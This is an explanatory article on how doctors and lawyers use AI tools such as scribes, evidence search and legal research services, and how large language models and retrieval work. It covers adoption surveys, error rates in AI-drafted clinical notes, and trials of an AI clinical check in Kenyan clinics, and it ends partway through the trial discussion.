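# AI tools in medical and legal advice: how they are used, how they affect professional judgement, and whether clients can trust the result

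## What AI tools do doctors and lawyers use, and how do they work?

Doctors and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the reading and writing that goes with their advice, and increasingly to help form the advice itself. Software marks suspicious areas on scans, drafts records of consultations, answers questions about drugs, finds court decisions, sorts documents and writes first drafts of letters and contracts. Radiologists have used image-reading programs since the late 1990s, and litigators have used document-sorting programs since around 2010. Most of the newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought LLMs to the general public. By 2026, in most surveys on the subject, a majority of the American doctors and lawyers who replied said they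 used some form of AI at work.

### Why patients and clients depend on professionals

People go to a doctor or a lawyer because they lack the knowledge to solve a problem themselves, and this also keeps them from judging the help they get. The outcome is a poor guide to quality, since many illnesses pass without treatment and a well-argued case can lose. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer has to take its quality on faith even after using it. Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that this gap in knowledge helps explain why society expects doctors, unlike ordinary businesses, to put the patient's welfare ahead of their own profit.

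Law and professional codes turn that expectation into duties for the professional, meaning the licensed clinician or lawyer who answers for the advice. The person who receives the advice is a patient in medicine and a client in law. Competence requires the knowledge and skill the matter calls for, and in American legal ethics it includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Confidentiality covers whatever the patient or client discloses, including when the professional types it into software. Candour means honesty about options, risks and mistakes. Lawyers also owe candour to the court, and may not knowingly misstate the law to a judge. A doctor who signs a note, or a lawyer who signs a brief, is personally responsible for its contents, no matter who or what drafted it.

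These duties still apply when AI does part of the work. Opinion 705, an ethics opinion for Texas lawyers, requires them to verify AI output independently before using it in client work, court filings or advice, according to Asurity's *Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice*, a company guide for practitioners. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, describes professional guidance under which the amount of checking should depend on the task and the tool. Lawyers should also have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do.

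### The main kinds of tool

An image reader analyses a scan, a photograph or a tissue slide and returns a mark on the image, a measurement or a score, such as the probability that a mammogram shows a tumour. Developers train it on images that specialists have labelled. Its typical errors are missed findings and false alarms.

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician must read, correct and sign. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript and an LLM condenses the transcript into a note, so a mistake can enter at either step. Scribes came first among the LLM-based medical tools because paperwork is a large part of what exhausts doctors. An article in the Miami Herald describes scribes as a first wave and says a second is now starting, with tools that offer doctors information and advice on diagnosis and treatment at the bedside.

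Much of that second wave is clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment during care. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as issuing an alert when two prescribed drugs interact, or compute a risk score from the patient's record. Newer ones accept a description of the case in ordinary language. With medical evidence search, a related type of tool, the doctor asks a question and receives a short summary of the research with references. OpenEvidence, an American company, runs the best-studied service of this type. UpToDate, an electronic reference work that doctors have used for decades, has added a chatbot to its articles, which are written by named specialists.

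Lawyers search for sources with legal research services such as Westlaw, which have long sold searchable databases of statutes and court decisions and now also offer written answers with citations. They use document review tools to sort the thousands of emails and contracts that a lawsuit or company purchase can involve. In the older method, lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant and the program ranks the rest. With an LLM, they can describe in a sentence what they are looking for. Other tools draft letters, contracts and briefs. Doctors also use AI to search for sources and draft text, but their image-reading tools have no real counterpart in law.

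These products are starting to overlap in what they do. The Miami Herald reports that Abridge, which makes AI scribes, is adding decision support. OpenEvidence also drafts patient handouts and helps with diagnostic reasoning, according to *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review of the service by a librarian and a library assistant at the University of Toronto. A good test result for one function of such a product doesn't show that its other functions work well.

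### How a language model answers without looking anything up

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because this choice usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers. The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality.

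None of these steps involves consulting a source. In 2023, a New York law firm needed to know whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit that a treaty, the Montreal Convention, sets for passengers' injury claims. One of its lawyers asked ChatGPT, which had no legal database to search. Court citations follow a rigid pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation and a page, which makes them easy to imitate. ChatGPT produced decisions that fitted the question and the citation pattern, but no court had issued them. The firm's lawyers submitted these decisions to the court, and the judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, sanctioned the lawyers.

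Such an output is a hallucination, a made-up statement or source that an LLM generates as if it were real. An unaided model can also fail without making anything up. Martyniuk and McNeil tested OpenEvidence with the question "cervical screening guidelines for female patients between the age of 18-30". An LLM with no search function would have to answer from its training text, which would include superseded guidelines and nothing published after a certain date. Its answer could be out of date even if real medical bodies had once made every recommendation in it.

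### How retrieval changes the answer, and where errors remain

Most specialised tools in both professions now use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents and then writes its answer from what it found. The screening question and the airline question go through the same stages.

Before users ask questions, the provider assembles the collection of documents and splits it into passages. In a common design, software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Anything the provider leaves out of the collection cannot appear in an answer. OpenEvidence has licences from publishers including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and Cochrane. When Martyniuk and McNeil asked it their screening question in April 2026, 12 of the 13 references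 in the answer were American. They also found that the service tends to answer as if the user were American, so a Canadian doctor has to specify the country to get suitable guidance. Similarly, a legal database may not cover a particular court's decisions or include the most recent rulings.

The doctor or lawyer then writes the query, and anything left out affects every later step. Routine screening advice does not apply to a woman with a weakened immune system, but the tool can take her condition into account only if the doctor mentions it. The lawyer has to supply the date of the injury, the date the airline filed for bankruptcy and the court that will hear the claim.

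The system then converts the query into an embedding too, compares it with those of the stored passages and selects the closest matches, often combining this with an ordinary keyword search. Because passages are matched by meaning rather than authority, a withdrawn screening guideline can match the question as closely as its replacement does. For the airline claim, a search may return a decision that a higher court has since overturned, or a passage in which a judge sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. Providers can add date filters and warnings about overturned cases, but the selection still varies. When Martyniuk and McNeil repeated their question on the same account four weeks later, using OpenEvidence's longer report function both times, the number of references rose from 13 to 23, compared with 74 in UpToDate's article on the topic.

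Finally, the LLM receives the question with the selected passages and writes the answer token by token, as before. Having real sources makes it much less likely to invent a citation, but it can still misread them. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended in 2018 that cervical screening start at 21, while the American Cancer Society recommended 25 in 2020. A summary can merge the two into a schedule that neither body recommends and still link correctly to both. In the legal answer, the LLM can report that a court laid down a rule when the court only assumed the point for the sake of argument.

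Early research on OpenEvidence fits this account. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that found only 11 studies, reports no fabricated citations but some errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. OpenEvidence performed best on questions that a guideline settles and less consistently in complex cases. Checking that a source exists takes seconds and would have exposed the false cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but checking that it supports the sentence attached to it takes longer, because someone has to read it. Legal research tools that use RAG need the same scrutiny, since they also still make mistakes.

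A tool that draws on a curated medical collection does not necessarily give better answers than a general-purpose model. JMIR, a journal of digital medicine, covered the dispute over a test in which general models outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Peer reviewers had objected that the answers to the standard test questions may have been in the general models' training data. The researchers responded with a test of 100 real questions from physicians, in which three doctors rated each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which tool had produced it. This avoids the problem of leaked answers but introduces a different bias. Ghassemi points out in the article that general models write more fluently, which raises their ratings for overall quality. OpenEvidence also disputed the choice of standard tests. The result does not establish which kind of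 tool is more accurate, but it is a good reason not to assume that the specialised one is.

### How many doctors use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one of 17 listed AI applications into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA added two applications to the list in 2026, but they probably account for only a little of the increase. The report's summary states that over 80% of respondents use AI professionally, but that figure (81%) includes another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice had.

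The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes followed at 30%. Help with diagnosis was at 17%.

A second source of evidence, which does not rely on doctors' self-reports, is a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. It covers about 270 million queries that about 950,000 American clinicians sent to OpenEvidence in the 30 months from January 2024. Over that period the service grew from 355 active users a month to 703,265, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. According to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), physicians made up 58% of the users, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants were the heaviest users per person. The average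 active user's monthly queries rose from 18 to nearly 40.

The researchers used an LLM to sort 38.8 million of the queries by purpose, and clinical decisions accounted for 51.9%. Treatment and management was the largest category of physicians' questions, at 33.1%, while diagnosis made up 13.9%. In the AMA's survey, too, doctors used AI more often to look up what to do than to work out what was wrong. Yet most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or examination questions, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*, an article for Swiss doctors. Much less is known about how reliable the tools are for choosing a treatment or dose.

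Between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the field, also lay outside the user's own specialty, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The share was highest in emergency medicine, as expected, because emergency doctors see every kind of illness. Still, doctors often consult the tool on subjects where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer.

The AMA's figure is a share of the physicians who chose to answer a survey, and it covers every kind of AI tool. The *JAMA* figures count logged queries on a single platform, so they exclude anyone who uses only a competitor, and they don't measure whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company, but those ties matter less for a count of queries than they would for a test of accuracy.

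### How many lawyers use AI

AI use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). The survey is useful because the bar can reach every lawyer licensed in the state, all of whom must be members, and has no AI product to sell. However, its announcement gives no response rate, and lawyers interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Among those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw's AI tools, the most popular product made for lawyers. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 53%. Some lawyers probably do that research in a general chatbot, which has no legal database unless they supply one.

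Companies that sell information or software to lawyers report higher numbers:

- In one survey, 70% of attorneys at law firms used AI at least once a week, and the share using it three or more times a week went from 27% to 47% in a year, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026).
- Of more than 700 lawyers who responded to another survey, 83% used AI at work, according to Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).
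- Nearly seven in ten of more than 1,300 legal professionals used generative AI in autumn 2025, according to a report by the software company 8am that LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers.

All three samples consist of people who agreed to answer a company's questions about technology, which tends to overrepresent users. Firm size also matters. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that described their technology in detail had AI tools made for legal work in 2025. However, firms without such tools had little reason to volunteer the details. *From Process to Evidence* cites surveys of legal aid staff in Illinois, in which 90% reported little or no AI use in 2024 and 74% reported using it in 2025. Individual lawyers often take up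 a tool before their employer does, and the same paper cites a figure of only about 40% for organisation-wide use in 2026.

Only one of the available surveys used a random sample, and it covers judges, who do not advise clients. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 502 of the 1,738 sitting federal judges and received 112 replies. About 38% of respondents did not use AI at all, and relatively few used it every week. More than three quarters of the selected judges did not reply, so the random sample gives less protection against bias than it seems to.

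More than half of American lawyers probably now use AI for some part of their work, though the exact share is unknown. The legal figures are all self-reported and include no log like OpenEvidence's, so they don't measure how many questions lawyers ask or how often those questions fall outside a lawyer's own field.

### Trust and reliance

Professionals can use AI tools widely without trusting them. Trust is the belief that a tool will get things right, while reliance is acting on its output. In the American Medical Association survey, 72% of physicians had AI in their practice, but 40% were as concerned about it as they were excited by it. A doctor who distrusts an AI scribe may still sign its notes unread because the next patient is waiting, while another may think highly of a diagnostic tool but never use it.

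*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, distinguishes how clinicians feel about AI, whether they accept its recommendations and how well they perform with it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Trust and reliance went together in that experiment, but neither shows that following the advice was correct.

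Professionals can rely on a machine too much, by accepting its output without the scrutiny it needs (automation bias), or too little, by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Both definitions assume a standard for how much scrutiny is enough, and checking in proportion to the task and the tool can supply one. Suppose p is the chance that an output is wrong, d is the share of such errors that a check would catch, and L is the harm an uncaught error would do. A check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, the burden of making it. The tool largely determines p, and the task determines L. A citation in a court filing takes a few minutes to look up, and a wrong one can lose the client's case, so a lawyer should check it even if the tool is wrong only once in several hundred times. The wording of an internal memo rarely needs as much checking.

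Acting on an output is then justified when the risk that remains after a sensible check is no greater than the risk of proceeding without the tool, which may mean relying on a hurried search or a guess. The hardest quantity to judge is d, because it depends on the person as well as the tool. An oncologist may notice a wrong chemotherapy dose at once, but an emergency doctor may not, and rereading the answer will not help. The useful check for the emergency doctor is to open the guideline or call the oncologist.

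## How accurate are medical notes written by AI?

Two studies with very different methods found at least one error in about a third of unedited drafts by AI scribes. The errors ranged from trivial to dangerous. In most studies, omissions were the most common type, and they are also the hardest to notice. An AI scribe's note should still be one of the easier AI outputs to check, because the clinician who signs it was present for the conversation.

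### From recording to signature

With the patient's agreement, the scribe records and transcribes the visit, and its LLM drafts a note with the history, examination findings, diagnosis and plan. The LLM has to organize what was said as well as shorten it. In an example from Medical Economics (2026), a patient mentions chest pain early on and breathlessness several minutes later, with a story about a grandchild's soccer game in between. The LLM has to put the two symptoms together and leave out the story.

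*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, most of them recordings of real clinicians or clinic visits, and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Another scribe changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, which looks like a speech recognition error. Other mistakes arose when the scribes drafted the notes. Two of the three products added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

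Once the clinician has edited and signed the draft, colleagues rely on it without having heard the conversation. As Fox and colleagues point out, a falsely recorded aspirin allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. One AI scribe listed a heart tracing (ECG) as done that day when the patient still had to book it, so the next doctor might not follow it up. Software that computes risk scores from the record would use the same false entries. These harms are plausible but have not been observed, since the studies that graded errors did not track what happened to patients afterwards.

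### How often the drafts are wrong

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 drafts from their own visits, usually within a few hours. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe included real information wrongly or attributed it to the wrong person, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Most errors were mild to moderate, but 5.3% of drafts had one graded 4 or 5. These included a false diagnosis of diabetes and an instruction the physician had never given, to start aspirin for ankle pain. The physicians worked from memory, so they could not report the omission of details they had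 forgotten.

Fox and colleagues avoided that problem by using transcripts, but AI models did most of the checking. They used one model to search each note for possible errors and a panel of models to challenge the more important ones, and counted only those the panel did not refute. They found at least one such error in 31.3% of notes, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of rates compatible with the data) of 27.0% to 35.6%. Some of these errors, such as invented names, sexes and dates, might not occur in a real clinic, where an AI scribe may have access to the patient's record. The rate was 24.8% when those three kinds of error were excluded.

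Between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes contained a confirmed error, depending on how strict the standard for counting errors was. An independent clinician who reviewed a sample of possible errors agreed with all 12 that the panel had confirmed, but also considered all four that it had rejected to be genuine. The published rate is therefore probably too low, unless clinicians tend to accept whatever someone flags for them. A scribe company's error rate means little unless the company also explains how it counted errors.

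Error rates also depend on what is counted. In a vendor-affiliated study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors found that 1.47% of note sentences contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. But if a note has 20 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, a 1.47% rate means that about a quarter of notes contain at least one. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits, but 23% in the census by Fox and colleagues. Measured as a share of notes, the omission rate in the census was 15.4%, close to the 18% at Davis.

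All 20 AI scribes that Ontario's procurement agency approved had made mistakes when the agency tested them on two simulated recordings, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Two recordings are too few to estimate the error rate of any single product.

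Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and studies comparing them with AI notes have had conflicting results. When the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, tested 11 AI scribes against 18 clinicians on recordings of standardised visits, the AI notes were consistently lower in quality, according to Respiratory Therapy. Those clinicians may have written more carefully than they would at the end of a full clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall and were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5), but they were slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83).

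### Whether clinicians read the drafts before signing

Ontario's minister responsible for procurement said in response to the audit that practitioners will always review the notes (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, considered the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. However, the auditor found that Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

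Human checking can greatly reduce errors in notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition alone mostly gets words wrong, which a reader can see. Omissions are harder to find, because the clinician has to realise that something is absent and reconstruct the visit from memory. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this brings back part of the work the AI scribe was meant to remove.

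Most of the evidence on how clinicians review scribe drafts comes from counts of the words they change. In 960 notes from the Davis pilot, the median share of words changed was 9%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. These counts don't show whether a physician read the whole draft. Physicians may leave a note unchanged because they found it correct or because they never read it, and they may skip some paragraphs of a note they edit.

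Many edits are also unrelated to errors. The Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, yet they edited 85% of the drafts with editing data. The two samples differ, but the gap is too wide for corrections alone to explain. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also rewrite drafts to suit the norms of their specialty, and put more effort into editing where billing and legal scrutiny is greater.

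In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. They were evidently filling gaps. Some of the additions may have been findings that no scribe could have captured from the recording, such as those from a knee examination done in silence. Clinicians may have deleted so little because the existing text was sound or because they accepted it too readily. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note, and count the errors that remain. Neither the Davis study nor the census by Fox and colleagues did this.

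### What the randomised trials found

The case for accepting drafts that need checking is that they save time and reduce exhaustion. Three randomised trials provide the best evidence:

- *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), compared two products with usual practice for two months, over about 72,000 visits.
- Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, present the University of Wisconsin trial, first published in 2025. Every practitioner eventually received the scribe, but three groups started at different, randomly assigned times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The practitioners wrote 71,487 notes over 24 weeks, 38% of them with the scribe.
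- Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had clinicians at Duke University use two products in turn. The trial had no group without a scribe.

| Trial | Clinicians and tools | Time on notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 physicians; Microsoft DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual practice | Nabla: 9.5% less than usual practice. DAX: no significant change | Scores about 7% better than usual practice with either tool |
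| Wisconsin | 66 practitioners; Abridge | About 22 minutes less a day | Exhaustion and disengagement down 0.44 points on a 5-point scale |
| Duke | 160 clinicians; products A and B | About 3 minutes less a day with B than with A | Lower with both tools; no meaningful difference between them |

The time savings are small. At UCLA, Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while a comparison group without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving on a note that a scribe drafted may be larger. The Wisconsin trial also found half an hour less work a day outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations,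 according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

A larger study without random assignment points to a similar effect. It followed five American hospital systems for more than two years and found that AI scribes were linked to 16 minutes less documentation time a day, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Human scribes may save more time. In emergency departments, they cut documentation time by 3.3 minutes a note, compared with 1.6 minutes for AI scribes, according to Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*.

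The effect on exhaustion looks more substantial, but the evidence comes from surveys of clinicians who had agreed to try a scribe and knew when they had one. Studies without a comparison group report large improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, though enthusiasm for a new tool could account for some of that drop. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, pooled the burnout results and found that the range in which the effect at a new site would probably fall included no benefit.

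The trials provide much weaker evidence on accuracy. UCLA asked physicians how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was "occasionally". Physicians also reported one mild safety event. The survey could only capture errors that physicians noticed. In Wisconsin, an LLM graded 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The thoroughness score deserves little weight because LLM graders tend to miss omissions, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) discusses. One grading prompt reproduced in the paper directs the model to consider everything in the note that is worded differently from the transcript, which doesn't cover facts missing from the note.

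### Whether patients get more attention

Many clinicians value AI scribes more for letting them stop typing and look at the patient than for saving time. In a pilot at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, 93% of doctors said they could give patients their full attention with a scribe (Berg, 2025, *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients "full attention"*). An infectious disease specialist quoted in Medical Economics described being able to look patients in the eye "without worrying I will forget what they are saying later". But a clinician who no longer tries to remember the conversation may be less able to spot what is missing from the draft note.

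Direct observation supports the claim about attention. In Singapore, observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians, with and without an AI scribe. Eye contact rose from 69.6% of the consultation without the scribe to 77.1% with it, while consultation length did not change significantly (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). The clinicians were experienced users, and the study did not randomly assign which visits used the scribe.

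Few researchers have asked patients, but those asked mostly agree that doctors pay them more attention when using an AI scribe. Of 39 patients surveyed in Singapore, 27 said that their doctor had focused on them more. All 39 had just had a visit with a scribe, so they could only compare it with their memory of earlier visits. In Wisconsin, patients described clinicians as more present and attentive, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part in the interviews. A follow-up to the UCLA trial, registered with ISRCTN as *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, is a fairer test because it compares the experiences of patients whose physicians were randomly assigned a scribe with those of patients whose physicians were not.

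## Do patients do better when clinicians have AI advice?

AI advice can improve clinicians' notes and decisions, but there is little evidence so far that it makes patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians who had an LLM checking their work wrote better notes, but their patients did not clearly do better over the next two weeks. The evidence is stronger for breast cancer screening, where AI that reads images helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers with less work. Researchers do not yet know whether this will reduce deaths.

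These studies measured different things. Process measures describe the care itself, such as whether a diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms, while patient outcomes describe what happens afterwards, such as recovery, a hospital stay or death. Studies of AI advice often rely on process measures because researchers can score them at every visit, whereas bad outcomes are rare in ordinary clinics and may take years to appear. Better scores on process measures matter to patients only if they lead to better health.

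### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and often has no senior colleague to ask. In 2024 Penda gave its officers an LLM they could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, a version of AI Consult that runs automatically.

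The officer types into the electronic record as usual. Each time the officer completes a key part of it, such as the main complaint, the test orders, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The accompanying instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

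- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can still leave the decision unchanged after a red alert.

Penda had to adjust when the check ran and what triggered a red alert. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised so many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the rule, fearing officers would start to ignore the alerts. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

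NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives an example of the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended that she check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

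### Fewer errors in the records

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. For 5,666 of these visits, 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records for errors. After a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

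Switching the tool on had alone achieved much less. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, a rate similar to that in the comparison group, where the software logged its alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it. The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians had apparently learned either to avoid some mistakes or to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

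These two explanations are hard to tell apart because the raters saw only the record. If a clinician listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down, the clinician appears to have skipped the examination. A prompt to write it down removes the apparent error without changing the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions.

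The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so it casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. OpenAI funded the study, supplied several of its authors and selected the raters.

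Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began a few days later. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and lost touch with very few. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

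The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with AI. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers gave an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Because treatment failure was rare, an odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a risk about 23% lower with AI.

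In an invented example of how this can happen, clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, so treatment fails more often at A whether or not the officers have AI.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, yet the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI went to clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

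The Kenyan trial was open to the same problem because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and the officers in the two groups saw unequal numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, Pipeline 90 with and 585 without, and Kawangware 329 with and 24 without. Adjusting for individual officers also limits the influence of any one busy officer whose patients had unusually many failures.

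The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not establish that AI helped. It is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 13 fewer to one more. Before adjustment, slightly more patients had treatment failures in the AI group than in the comparison group. NPR's description of the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant could give the opposite impression. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

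There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial, including six deaths, and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

### Why better notes did not bring fewer treatment failures

The notes in the trial did improve. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. Patients might not have benefited measurably within 14 days for several reasons.

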